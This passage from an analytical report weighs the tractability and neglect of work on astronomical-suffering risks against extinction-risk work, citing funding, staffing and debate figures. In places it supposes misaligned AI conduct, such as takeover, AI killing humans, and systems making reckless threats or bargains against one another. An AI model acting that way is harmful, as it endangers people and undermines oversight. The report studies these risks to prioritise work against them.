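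An outcome can also be easy to avoid without being tractable. Most people avoid being struck by lightning without trying, so a campaign against lightning would save few lives. In the worked example, humanity already has a 99.9% chance of avoiding an s-risk outcome and a 90% chance of avoiding extinction. Tractability depends on how much of the remaining 0.1% or 10% extra work can remove, and we can infer little about that from the size of the target.

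Part of the reasoning counts against the idea that extreme suffering is easier to avoid. Althaus and Gloor, like DiGiovanni, think that a bad future is easier to reach by accident than a good one. If so, the range of bad futures to avoid is larger than the range of good ones to aim for.

The argument is stronger if somebody can give a powerful AI system lasting instructions. Telling it not to create minds in agony requires only an account of agony, whereas telling it to create the best possible future requires a complete account of what is good. But telling it not to kill everyone is at least as simple, and agony is still hard to define, because a wrong definition could leave out some victims.

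### Many routes may need many remedies

People who think s-risks are fairly likely often point out that s-risks could come about by many separate routes. But if each route needs its own remedy, having many of them makes s-risks harder to prevent. In the earlier example of ten independent routes, closing one completely only lowers the chance of at least one s-risk from 9.6% to 8.6%.

S-risks would be easier to reduce if they shared a cause. In the version where every route needs a condition with a 20% chance, closing one route lowers the total risk from 8.0% to 7.4%, while halving the chance of the condition lowers it to 4.0%. S-risks could therefore be fairly likely and still depend on a single condition, but somebody has to identify that condition and know how to change it. Baumann tries to do this in his work on risk factors.

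Extinction could also happen in several ways, though people have studied them for longer. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that we know the most plausible sources of existential risk and have some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. Biosecurity and AI safety are fairly specific places to intervene, whereas no single thing we could change would make the long-term future better. Nuño Sempere objected in a comment that human extinction would require historically very rare or unprecedented events, so it is hard to be sure that the known sources account for most of the risk.

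### What extinction work can show for itself

The clearest success is the search for asteroids. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. It reached the goal around 2011, and none of the asteroids found is known to be on course to hit Earth in the next century. If astronomers have now found about 95% of asteroids this large, the estimated chance of an unexpected impact by one is roughly a twentieth of what it would be without the search.

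The survey showed that most of the feared danger did not exist, and it would have given people time to act if it had. In 2022, NASA tested one way to act when it changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. But asteroids were always a small part of extinction risk, and nobody can do a similar survey of the engineered viruses and AI systems that might be built in the next few decades.

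For those larger risks, the evidence consists mainly of estimates. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose measures for the United States including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, testing waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk in that decade of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the measures would remove about a twentieth of it.

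They then value the reduction as American agencies value road safety:

- A catastrophe that kills five billion of at most nine billion people gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying.
- Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
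- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of that benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the measures pass the test even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure and less cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

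The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours. They judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. Nearly all the spending they itemise is for biological risks, with at most $10 billion for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures. The cost of the package is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reducing the risk from AI.

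The case that extinction risk is easier to reduce than s-risk has firmer support for pandemics, because governments could justify preventive measures by their effect on ordinary pandemics alone. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics on that scale have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Any reduction in extinction risk would be an added benefit, whereas s-risk work has no comparable separate justification.

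### The cost of a hundredth of a percentage point

People who fund work to reduce extinction risk sometimes ask how much it costs to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The figures above and earlier in the report give a wide range of costs when converted to this measure.

| Basis of the estimate | Disaster averted | Cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious figure | Five billion or more deaths within a decade | Up to $40 billion |
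| Shulman and Thornley, preferred figure | The same | Up to $8 billion |
| Surveys of researchers, as Clatterbuck summarises them | Extinction | $100 million to $10 billion |
| The worked case | Extinction | $100 million |

The first two rows are averages for a very large government programme, so a charity that picks the best opportunities might pay much less. Still, the worked case is at the optimistic end of the researchers' range. If the pessimistic end is right, an extra dollar reduces extinction risk by only a hundredth as much, and s-risk work looks 100 times better by comparison. But the assumption that doubling the s-risk budget removes 1% of the risk has even less support, and could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

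Knowing the cost would still leave the benefit in doubt. A voter in an online debate about extinction complained that preventing it only kicks the can down the road, and a simple model supports the complaint. Suppose every century carries the same extinction risk r, and every century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

Removing this century's extinction risk entirely raises the future's expected value to v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. The gain is v, however large the risk is. If r is 10%, the expected value rises from 9v to 10v. The philosopher David Thorstad has used such models to argue that reducing extinction risk is less valuable when the risk is high, unless the danger is temporary. Someone who thinks the next century or two are unusually dangerous can accept the mathematics and still expect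 an enormous benefit, because humanity would be fairly safe afterwards.

Thorstad's point also applies to s-risks. If humanity is likely to die out within a few centuries whatever anyone does, it will have less time to cause astronomical suffering.

Another doubt is that the worlds most in need of saving may have the worst futures. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), from a group that researches how to prepare for superintelligent AI, gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible one. A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they did so in the badly run world. The future they saved is therefore worth 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% they might have expected from weighting the two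 futures equally.

The same reasoning applies to people who avert an s-risk, but it reduces the value of their work less. The world they save is probably also badly run and headed for a mediocre future, but this matters little if the suffering they prevent is bad enough.

Safety measures by AI companies and governments are also evidence about how tractable extinction risk is, but the evidence is mixed. When a company pauses training because of an accident or a legislature passes a safety law, fear of disaster has changed what powerful people do, which suggests the risk is more tractable. But training can resume before anyone has fixed the underlying problem, a law may leave out the most dangerous systems, and a company may drop a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead, so we can't infer from these measures how much the chance of extinction has changed.

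### Feedback and warnings

People learn faster when they can see the results of their work. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, Baumann agrees that the lack of feedback is a major problem for s-risk work, but says it affects all attempts to influence the long-term future. He doubts that working on present-day suffering would solve this problem. Campaigners for an animal welfare law find out whether it passes, but not whether it reduces suffering centuries later.

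Extinction work suffers from this less than Baumann's comparison suggests, because much of it also addresses smaller disasters. Each new outbreak shows how quickly health agencies detect a pathogen and how long a vaccine takes to develop. Outbreaks are imperfect tests, since a virus designed to kill everyone would behave differently from influenza, but they can reveal that a safeguard doesn't work. For s-risks, researchers can test whether an AI system makes reckless commitments in a bargaining game, but that is much further removed from astronomical suffering than an outbreak is from an extinction-level pandemic.

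Close calls can also persuade people to act. Shulman and Thornley cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, several declassified nuclear false alarms and a series of leaks from biological laboratories. These events clearly could have killed many people. S-risks may not produce such clear warnings. If a company ran millions of programs that could suffer, it might never learn that they could, and outsiders might not believe it. Billions of animals have lived in factory farms for decades without most people treating this as a warning about the future. Conflict between AI systems is an exception, because a damaging clash would alarm even people with no interest in digital minds.

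### Who wants the problem solved?

Almost everybody has a selfish reason to prevent extinction, so a campaigner only has to convince people that the threat is real. Forethought calculates that Americans would in principle pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. It doesn't expect governments to spend that much, but thinks some of this demand will lead to action as the danger becomes more obvious.

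Someone trying to protect digital minds may also have to persuade people to care about them, and perhaps to make sacrifices for them. Forethought expects that some people will oppose rights for AI systems out of self-interest, even if granting them is right. Not every s-risk requires this kind of persuasion. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, distinguishes outcomes that are bad for everyone from those that only a minority who care about animals or artificial minds consider bad. Nearly everyone would want to prevent permanent rule by a sadistic dictator, for example.

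Tractability also depends on whether one actor can do something useful alone. A foundation can stockpile masks and a company can fund research on alignment, but rules for settling space would need many governments to agree. Some of the s-risk work on AI needs no such agreement. A single company can use inoculation prompting or test its models for reckless commitments, and few people have a reason to object.

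Early s-risk work is also more likely to be irrelevant because many of the decisions that could cause astronomical suffering would come after advanced AI arrives, when AI systems may be able to do far more research on prevention than people can do now. Forethought thinks that this often justifies a large discount on early work, but that such work can be well worth doing even after a 90% discount. In the worked case, a 90% discount has the same effect as the tenfold drop in tractability considered earlier. Extinction work is then favoured when ws is 1 but not when ws is 10. The discount does not apply to early work that affects decisions people will make soon, such as which values companies give their AI systems.

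### When well-meant work does harm

In the podcast interview, Baumann describes several ways s-risk work could increase suffering. Research on artificial sentience might help someone create sentient AI before society is ready to treat it well. Published descriptions of terrible outcomes could give malicious people ideas. He worries most that clumsy advocates could cause a backlash by making concern for digital minds look ridiculous or turning it into a partisan issue.

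Work to prevent extinction has similar dangers. Scientists who modify a virus to learn how to stop it may accidentally release it or publish instructions for making it. Work that makes AI systems more reliable can also make them more profitable, and so speed up the race to develop them. Shulman and Thornley recommend measures to reduce nuclear risk but acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of those measures.

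Work on extinction risk and work on s-risks differ in how confident people can be that a project will help rather than backfire. If backfiring would do as much harm as success would do good, a project that is 90% likely to help has an expected benefit of 80% of what success would bring, while one that is 60% likely to help has only 20%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for either field. But a stockpile of masks will rarely make a pandemic more lethal, and it is much harder to predict how a new theory of bargaining will affect AI systems that don't yet exist.

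Baumann thinks the priority should be to learn more and to build a community of people who could act later, when they understand the problem better. This lowers the risk of a premature mistake, but a larger community can still publish harmful ideas or push for the wrong policy. The strategy also helps only if the important decisions come late enough for that community to influence them.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

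A deeper worry, which philosophers call cluelessness, is that nobody can tell whether an action will make the long-term future better or worse. In its mild form, this can be ignored. Holding a door open may change who meets whom, and so which children are born for centuries afterwards, but there is no reason to expect those changes to be bad rather than good. The problem is serious when there are reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, concern for digital minds might protect them, but it might also make them more useful as hostages.

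Baumann (2020) explains why influence over the distant future is hard to achieve. Later generations can reverse most of what we do, and they may be better placed to solve their own problems. A larger future also has more people shaping it. If a future contains a million times as many victims but a million times as many people share control over it, each person's expected influence on the total is no greater than in a small future. This would remove the case for long-term work unless people today have unusual power. Baumann thinks they might, because they can influence all later generations, who cannot influence them.

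DiGiovanni takes the worry further. To calculate an action's expected value, we need to know its possible outcomes, but we have never thought of many of them and have only a vague idea of others. Suppose a project's foreseeable effects would reduce suffering by 1 unit, and its unforeseen effects could reduce or increase it by up to 10. The total would lie between a reduction of 11 units and an increase of 9. The project looks worthwhile if we assume that good and bad surprises cancel out, but DiGiovanni argues that we have no grounds for that assumption. If the estimate for every option, including doing nothing, includes both large benefits and large harms, then no option is better than the others from an impartial point of view.

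His argument applies to both s-risk work and extinction work, but extinction work can also be justified by its near-term benefits. A good pandemic defence is fairly sure to save many people alive today, whatever happens in a million years, and people can care about that without being impartial between all beings at all times. Most s-risk work has no comparable near-term benefit.

However, preventing extinction may not improve the long-term future, because people may know how to make human survival more likely without knowing whether survival will be good. Kruus finds that under a strong form of this uncertainty, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. By contrast, hardly anyone doubts that preventing astronomical suffering would be good, but it is much less clear which present actions would prevent it. A person's choice between the two fields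 will therefore depend partly on which uncertainty they think is worse.

Baumann thinks complete pessimism goes too far. Enlightenment writers who promoted democracy and the rule of law could reasonably expect to do good, and in his view they did. The example is encouraging but selective, because we remember those writers partly for the success of their ideas. Other reformers were just as confident and caused great harm.

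Advanced AI might make lasting influence easier. Tyler John argued in reply to Davidmanheim that people could build powerful AI systems whose goals stay fixed in ways we understand, and that such systems would determine what happens across the reachable universe. Derek Shiller suggested more modestly that technology could help institutions keep their purposes for much longer. Davidmanheim answered that alignment research is already trying to give AI systems well-understood goals, and that powerful systems with simple goals would almost certainly be disastrous. If John is right, the next few decades are a rare chance to prevent s-risks, but a mistake made in that period could last as long as a success.

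### The debate of 2025

In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a debate week on a closely related question. *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025) invited users to mark on a scale whether they thought the next unit of effort would do more good by making our extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive. The second option includes preventing s-risks, but also many other goals, such as improving government and setting fairer rules for settling space.

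Many of the comments in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) were about tractability. One user, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Another thought that people overestimate how well they can predict the effects of their actions, and that extinction is one of the very few things whose effects would last. A third, zdgroff, was more confident that improving the future would be good than that survival would be, and suspected that improving the future was not much less tractable. Shiller pointed out that everyone has reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about decisions that could lock in the future's direction. When one participant wrote that he had no idea which option was better, DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view.

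The question was also hard to interpret. By "our" extinction, the organisers meant the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. If an AI system killed every human and carried on, that would not count as extinction. One voter ignored this definition because it was so far from the ordinary meaning. Cotton-Barratt accepted it, and so counted most work on AI risk as improving the future, even though much of that work is meant to stop AI from killing people. The same research could therefore be used to argue for either side. Another Forum user, jackva, criticised the exercise, arguing that few projects differ predictably in whether they prevent extinction or improve the future, and that discussing such trade-offs in public puts people off.

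That August, the philosopher William MacAskill, who had taken part in the debate week, made a fuller case for improving the future in *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). His example assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the future, if we survive, will be worth only 10% of the best we could achieve. Eliminating the risk to survival would then gain 2% of the value of the best possible future (20% of 10%). Ensuring that survivors achieve the best future would gain 72% (80% of the missing 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the value of survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

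But completely solving the second problem means hitting Althaus and Gloor's bull's-eye, and MacAskill agrees that a truly flourishing future is a narrow target. He regards doubts about tractability as the strongest objection to his view. Forethought, which published the essays, guesses that improving the future is about 100 times larger in scale than securing survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Together, these guesses imply that improving the future is between 10 and 1,000 times more valuable at the margin. Yet Forethought claims only that the two are of roughly comparable priority, evidently because it doesn't trust its figures enough to take their product literally.

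Forethought is optimistic about work on better futures mainly because of the history of AI safety. A decade earlier, work on AI takeover had looked hopelessly speculative, and there was almost nowhere to do it. Research and new organisations changed that, and Forethought expects the same to happen with better futures. This history shows that a field can learn to use money and people well, but the existence of dozens of organisations doesn't show that they have reduced the risk. The Forum returned to the essays in April 2026, as *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) announced.

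MacAskill counts s-risks as part of the problem of improving the future, and says they might be the top priority for people with certain values and views about tractability. But his essays are mostly about making good futures better, so Forethought's estimates of tractability do not apply directly to s-risks. His claim that ordinary survival would achieve only a tenth of what is possible does make preventing extinction less valuable in the comparison.

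Suppose the good future in the worked case is worth only 0.1, with ws now measured against the best possible future. The advantage of s-risk work over extinction work then rises from 2 times to about 11 times when ws is 1, and from 11 times to about 114 times when ws is 10. If s-risk work were also 100 times less tractable than the worked case assumes, which is the pessimistic end of Forethought's range, extinction work would be about nine times better when ws is 1, and the two would be nearly equal when ws is 10.

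## How neglected are s-risks, and does neglect make extra work more valuable?

In the worked example, much of the advantage of s-risk work came from an assumed hundredfold gap between the two budgets. The real gap could be as wide as 300 to 1 or narrower than 2 to 1, depending on whether one compares money or people and on how much work with other aims also counts as s-risk work.

### Money and people

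80,000 Hours think that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, a figure they first published in 2022. Their figure of about 1,000 people in AI alignment and control is newer, and they support it with Stephen McAleese's 2025 estimate of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical AI safety researchers.

These figures imply at least 20 people working on alignment and control for each person working on s-risks, but only if the s-risk field has not grown in the roughly three years between the two counts. McAleese put the AI safety field at only about 400 people in 2022, so the ratio then was closer to 8 to 1. If the s-risk field has since grown as fast as AI safety, it now has nearly 140 people and the ratio is still 8 to 1.

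80,000 Hours names only two key organisations in the field. The larger, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London, spent £2.36 million (about $3.1 million) in 2024 and took in £2.31 million, according to the Charity Commission's summary of its accounts, *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. *CLR Budget 2024* allocates more than half of planned spending to staff and about 4–7% to computing. For 2026, CLR asked donors for $400,000. It wanted to hire one to three researchers for its experiments on AI personas, another researcher to study when s-risk work is safe to carry out, and a community coordinator.

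The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) is far smaller. Its seven people do the work of about five full-time staff. Its budget has usually been around $125,000 a year, and it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. A co-founder explained that the budget can support seven people because he takes no regular salary and the others accept moderate pay.

Together the two organisations spend about $3.3 million a year. 80,000 Hours put spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion, about 300 times as much, but deliberately chose a high estimate. The $3.3 million also leaves out people who study s-risks at universities or in their own time. Even so, the gap between the two fields seems to be much larger in money than in people. Donors should therefore give more weight to the gap in money, and people choosing a career to the gap in people.

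How much more money biosecurity gets than s-risk work depends heavily on which spending one counts. The world spent around $130 billion in 2024 on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks, but most of that would not help against a new engineered virus. Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert, weighted the spending by its relevance to catastrophic pandemics and got $1–10 billion. 80,000 Hours think that less than $100 million goes to the measures that look most effective in the worst cases. Biosecurity has about 3,000 times as much money as s-risk work by Lewis's upper figure, but only about 30 times as much by the 80,000 Hours figure.

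### Counting work with other aims

Lewis's method, which removes irrelevant spending from a large total, can also be applied to s-risks, where it adds relevant work to a small total. Research on cooperative AI, which tries to prevent bad outcomes when AI systems interact, could prevent some of the conflicts behind agential s-risks. Work on AI welfare could reduce incidental s-risks. 80,000 Hours estimates that tens of people work on preventing AI-enabled concentrations of power and only a handful on the treatment of digital minds.

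These neighbouring fields are small too, but they can easily be larger than the explicit s-risk field. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million for that group alone, to continue its work on AI-enabled coups and to start on subjects such as digital rights and space governance. That is more than both s-risk organisations spend in a year.

The table shows how the comparison changes as the definition widens. It keeps the other assumptions of the worked case and compares s-risk work only with AI alignment and control. The figure of 100 people in neighbouring fields is a guess, because there is no good count of cooperative AI researchers. The shares of alignment work that help with s-risks are also guesses. The last two columns show how many times more valuable an extra unit of s-risk work is than an extra unit of extinction work.

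| What counts as s-risk work | Alignment resources per unit of s-risk resources | Advantage of s-risk work, ws = 1 | ws = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by the two s-risk organisations | 300 | 6 | 33 |
| 50 people working explicitly on s-risks | 20 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, plus 100 people in neighbouring fields | 6.7 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| The same, plus a tenth of all alignment work | 4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
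| The same, plus half of all alignment work | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Someone who counts related work generously will conclude that s-risks are not very neglected and that an extra person should work on reducing extinction risk. The last row is probably too generous, because work should count for little when we don't know whether it helps. Gloor thinks it is hard to tell whether extra alignment work raises or lowers s-risks on balance, since it may turn some ordinary failures into near misses.

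The wider counts also assume, often wrongly, that neighbouring researchers do the same work an s-risk researcher would do. A thousand people could study how to keep AI systems honest without any of them studying whether those systems will make reckless threats against one another, and work on threats would be as neglected as before. It would also be a mistake to count neighbouring work here and then lower the estimate of tractability because other people have already tried the best ideas, since that would subtract the same work twice.

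### Why the field is so small

People may neglect s-risks for reasons unrelated to whether the work is useful. Astronomical suffering is horrible to think about, which gives people a motive to believe that it will never matter. Hardly anybody has a self-interested reason to prevent it. 80,000 Hours point out that future generations cannot vote or buy things, and that farmed animals have no political or economic power. The victims of most s-risks would be future beings, and many would not be human.

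Donors' preference for causes they can see can badly skew giving. The Donkey Sanctuary, which gives working donkeys a comfortable retirement, is one of Britain's best-funded animal charities. Its income in 2023 was £53.3 million, more than 17 times that of the Center on Long-Term Risk, though few people, if any, think retired donkeys are a bigger problem than the worst possible futures.

S-risks are also associated with suffering-focused ethics. Gloor recalls that he and others with suffering-focused values took up s-risks because such disasters would matter so much by their values, not because they seemed especially likely or easy to prevent. People who value happiness and suffering equally could easily assume that s-risks are not their concern, even though they too would hate to see a galaxy full of misery. The Center for Reducing Suffering still both researches s-risks and promotes suffering-focused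 ethics, which may strengthen that impression.

Another reason for the neglect is that s-risks such as suffering software and blackmail between superintelligent machines sound like science fiction, and a young researcher may not want to explain them to a future employer. Such ideas can come to seem less strange, as the idea of an AI takeover has since 2015, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. 80,000 Hours now lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", next to the moral status of digital minds, although only 11 of the several hundred items on its site about world problems carry the s-risk tag.

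The field may also be small because capable people have looked for something useful to do and found little. Its small size is weak evidence for this. Suppose that, among problems as strange and unpleasant as this one, the field stays tiny for half of the promising problems and nine in ten of the hopeless ones. Someone who started with a 50% chance that s-risk work is promising should then lower it only to 36% on learning that the field is tiny.

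Insiders' conclusions are better evidence. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Jesse Clifton (2025) explained that he was stepping down as the Center's executive director because he had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether trying to reduce s-risks lowers or raises expected suffering. For six years before that, he had thought reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world. The other researchers on the Center's conceptual team had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors wrote that the mission should continue, although they accepted that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that the low probability of s-risks makes it harder to find reliable ways of reducing them.

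Clifton's doubts deserve more weight than an outsider's, because people rarely give up the work they have built their careers on without strong reasons. He still had projects to work on but could not tell whether they would help, which is the problem of cluelessness again. Not everyone who shared his doubts left the subject. DiGiovanni, who was on the conceptual team, has continued developing safe Pareto improvements, and Clifton is still a trustee of the Center.

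### What a neglected field offers

If the bad reasons explain most of the neglect, the first people to look should find easy gains. 80,000 Hours' *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* lists s-risks and suggests that someone who finds a way to help could make an outsized difference. Finding a way is hard, but newcomers have sometimes done it quickly. Daniel Tan was a summer fellow at the Center in 2025 and the lead author of its inoculation prompting study that same year. Niels Warncke was a fellow in 2024 and was leading the Center's experimental research a year later.

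Such fast careers would be unusual in a mature science, where a newcomer may need a decade to reach the frontier. They could also mean that the Center had few senior people to choose from.

Researchers have more left to discover about reducing s-risks because most AI safety work was not designed with them in mind. A team trying to prevent an AI takeover has little reason to ask which kinds of takeover would involve more suffering, even though its choices may affect how much suffering a takeover would involve. Gloor gives the example of an AI system with "little to lose". If a system wants only paperclips, almost any outcome without them is about as bad as possible, whether that is an empty universe or a human utopia, so the system may bargain recklessly. A system that also cared somewhat about other outcomes would have a reason to be careful. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still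 try to make a misaligned system more like the second one.

Another of his examples is "hyperexistential separation", which means designing an AI system so that no small fault could make it pursue the outcomes people most want to avoid. If a program scores futures by how much people enjoy them, a single misplaced minus sign might make it pursue misery instead. A developer worried only about extinction would also want to avoid this mistake, but would treat it as one failure among many, while someone worried about s-risks would look for it first.

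According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all its work in 2013, and it spent only $28,422 in 2014. In 2024 it spent about 100 times as much. If returns were logarithmic, a dollar would have achieved about 100 times as much in 2014 as in 2024. This is hard to believe, because in 2014 the organisation was still working out what to study. The example supports Cotton-Barratt's suspicion that the logarithmic law fails in very young fields.

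Outsiders also have trouble judging which gains remain, because much of the Center's research on when and how to act is not public. A newcomer may spend months on an idea that someone has already examined and dropped.

### Why more money may not buy more progress

80,000 Hours think that work on s-risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but they know of fewer high-impact openings in it than in their top priority areas. Those openings are not necessarily worse, and ten good jobs would be a lot for a field of 50 people, but a person who wants to help has to find one and may have to create it. 80,000 Hours also advise people to understand the area well before they try to achieve anything substantial, because so little about it is certain. A new researcher may therefore spend the first year or two mostly learning.

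New researchers need experienced people to teach them. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship but accepted four people, to keep standards high and give each fellow enough attention. It accepted ten in 2024 and eight in 2026. The fellowship had plenty of applicants, and AI safety as a whole similarly attracts many promising beginners but lacks experienced researchers to supervise them. If each senior researcher can supervise two beginners, a donation that pays for a third beginner does little good until someone else becomes senior.

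The accounts do not clearly show whether money is also scarce. The Center planned a smaller budget for 2023 because of a funding shortfall, yet its accounts for that year show income of £3.04 million and spending of £2.01 million. Some of the income may have arrived late or been meant for later years, and the Center tries to keep a year's costs in reserve. Its income then fell, and in 2024 it spent slightly more than it received. An extra donation is therefore more likely to have mattered after 2024 than in the years of surplus.

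Small organisations are also fragile. After Clifton left the Center in January 2025, Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director, but Taylor left that August. The Center kept its research and summer fellowship going, but it cut back its broader community work because so many people had left. The two resignations, which a large institute could have absorbed, changed who led the research and delayed work that might have attracted new people.

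This especially lowers the value of long projects. If a project depends on one supervisor who has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year, the chance that the supervisor is still there after three years is about 51%. Donors can reduce the problem by funding a second person who understands the work, but they would then pay more for the same research. The Center's plan to hire a conceptual researcher "to ensure continuity" is an attempt to reduce this problem.

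People who leave the s-risk field may still be useful elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) reported that its former summer fellows have gone on to the AI safety groups ARC and Redwood Research, and to Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy. A former fellow at an AI safety group may notice an s-risk that colleagues would miss. No headcount of the s-risk field includes this kind of influence, which might be one of the better returns on the Center's spending.

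### Will somebody do it later?

Baumann's point that later generations may be better placed to solve their own problems also matters for neglectedness. If thousands of well-informed people will work on s-risks before anything irreversible happens, one more person working on them today adds little.

How neglected s-risks are depends on the time available, because future work counts too. By McAleese's figures, the AI safety field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Suppose the s-risk field starts with 50 people and grows at that rate. Over ten years it would do about 3,500 person-years of work, compared with 500 without growth. If progress depends on the logarithm of total work, an extra person-year today would be worth only a seventh as much with growth as without it. But if the important decisions come within two years, the field would do 120 person-years with growth and 100 without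 it, so growth would hardly change the value of extra work.

People who expect superintelligent AI very soon have less reason to leave s-risks to their successors or to spend time on training, which is useful only later. People who expect it to take longer have more reason to do both. An extra researcher's direct contribution shrinks as the field grows, but one who helps the field grow faster may have a large effect. Someone who recruits two capable people in 2027 achieves more than two years of average research would.

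The same reasoning applies to extinction. If both fields grow at the same rate, an extra person adds less in each, but the comparison between them does not change. The comparison therefore depends on which field grows faster. As AI becomes more alarming, public demand for protection from extinction will probably grow faster than demand for protecting digital minds. This suggests that the gap between the two fields will widen, which strengthens the case for s-risk work now, except on s-risks that would also hurt powerful people.

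AI systems that do research could affect how neglected s-risks are more than new human researchers could. Even if these systems become good at technical problems, s-risks will stay neglected if nobody asks them to work on the subject. A small field could direct an enormous amount of AI work if a few people prepared clear questions in advance. That would favour writing down problems precisely over having people try to solve them. This approach would fail if the problems required value judgements that people do not want to leave to AI.

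### Are the right people working on it?

Gloor has argued that alignment researchers may be better placed to reduce s-risks than the people who founded the field. The founders began with a kind of outcome that would be terrible by their values and searched for ways it might happen, whereas most researchers start with a problem and ask how to fix it. He admits that this invites bias, because people who look for reasons to fear something tend to find them. This approach also selects people for their motivation, but the most promising work on s-risks from AI often requires understanding how developers build and train the systems.

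He accepts that reducing s-risks means predicting events further ahead than forecasters have shown they can. But he argues that agents are more predictable than circumstances. An agent with lasting goals keeps pursuing them across many environments, so people who can shape the goals of the first very powerful AI systems may influence the distant future without foreseeing its details. Alignment researchers know most about shaping those goals. If it is still too early to act, they will at least be the first to notice when that changes.

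The argument applies only to some alignment researchers and some s-risks. Gloor has in mind researchers who think about how the future as a whole might unfold, not specialists who would rather stay with one technical problem. Some s-risks also call for other skills. For example, a campaign for the legal protection of digital minds needs people who understand politics, and knowing about training methods would help them only modestly.

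The skills gap has also narrowed since Gloor first described it. The Center on Long-Term Risk had only recently begun to work with language models then, and it now devotes one of its two main programmes to them. Its plans for 2026 included more collaboration with the wider AI safety community, which fits Gloor's view that the founders' knowledge of s-risks is most useful when combined with other people's technical skill.

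If he is right, the number of people who call themselves s-risk researchers is a poor measure of what the field lacks. Ten new people with strong motivation but little technical knowledge would raise that number by a fifth or more, but they might achieve less than one respected alignment researcher who spent one day a week on s-risks.

### What one more person or donation could add

A new full-time researcher would enlarge the s-risk field by at least 2%, compared with about 0.1% for alignment and control. Whether that is enough depends on what each field can achieve. 80,000 Hours find it plausible that 10,000 determined people could lower the risk of catastrophe from AI by about one percentage point, or an average of 0.0001 points each. In the worked case, 50 s-risk researchers would match this per person if together they removed about 0.5% of all s-risk with ws at 10, or 2.5% with ws at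 1. Nobody has shown that the existing researchers have met even the lower target.

The new researcher's effect also depends on their experience. A beginner needs supervision and may get more of it in a larger AI safety group, then could bring the skills back to s-risk work later. An experienced person who can lead a project and supervise others would ease the shortage of supervision that limits everyone else. The Center's recent departures make such a person more valuable than you would guess from its headcount.

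The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is the clearest case of a modest donation making a difference, since individual donors provide all its funding. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sets a goal of $200,000 for 2026. The first $100,000 would keep its key staff. The full amount would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, a larger introductory fellowship and more events. A gift of $20,000 would be a tenth of its yearly budget. The gift's effect is much less clear, because CRS mostly produces essays, books and training, and nobody can trace how these affect the far future.

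The Center on Long-Term Risk costs more per person but does the technical work that AI companies are most likely to use. It has institutional funders, including Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a private gift may partly replace money they would have given. Both appeals were for 2026, so before giving now, a donor should ask which posts are still unfilled and whether that is for lack of salary funding or lack of a suitable candidate.

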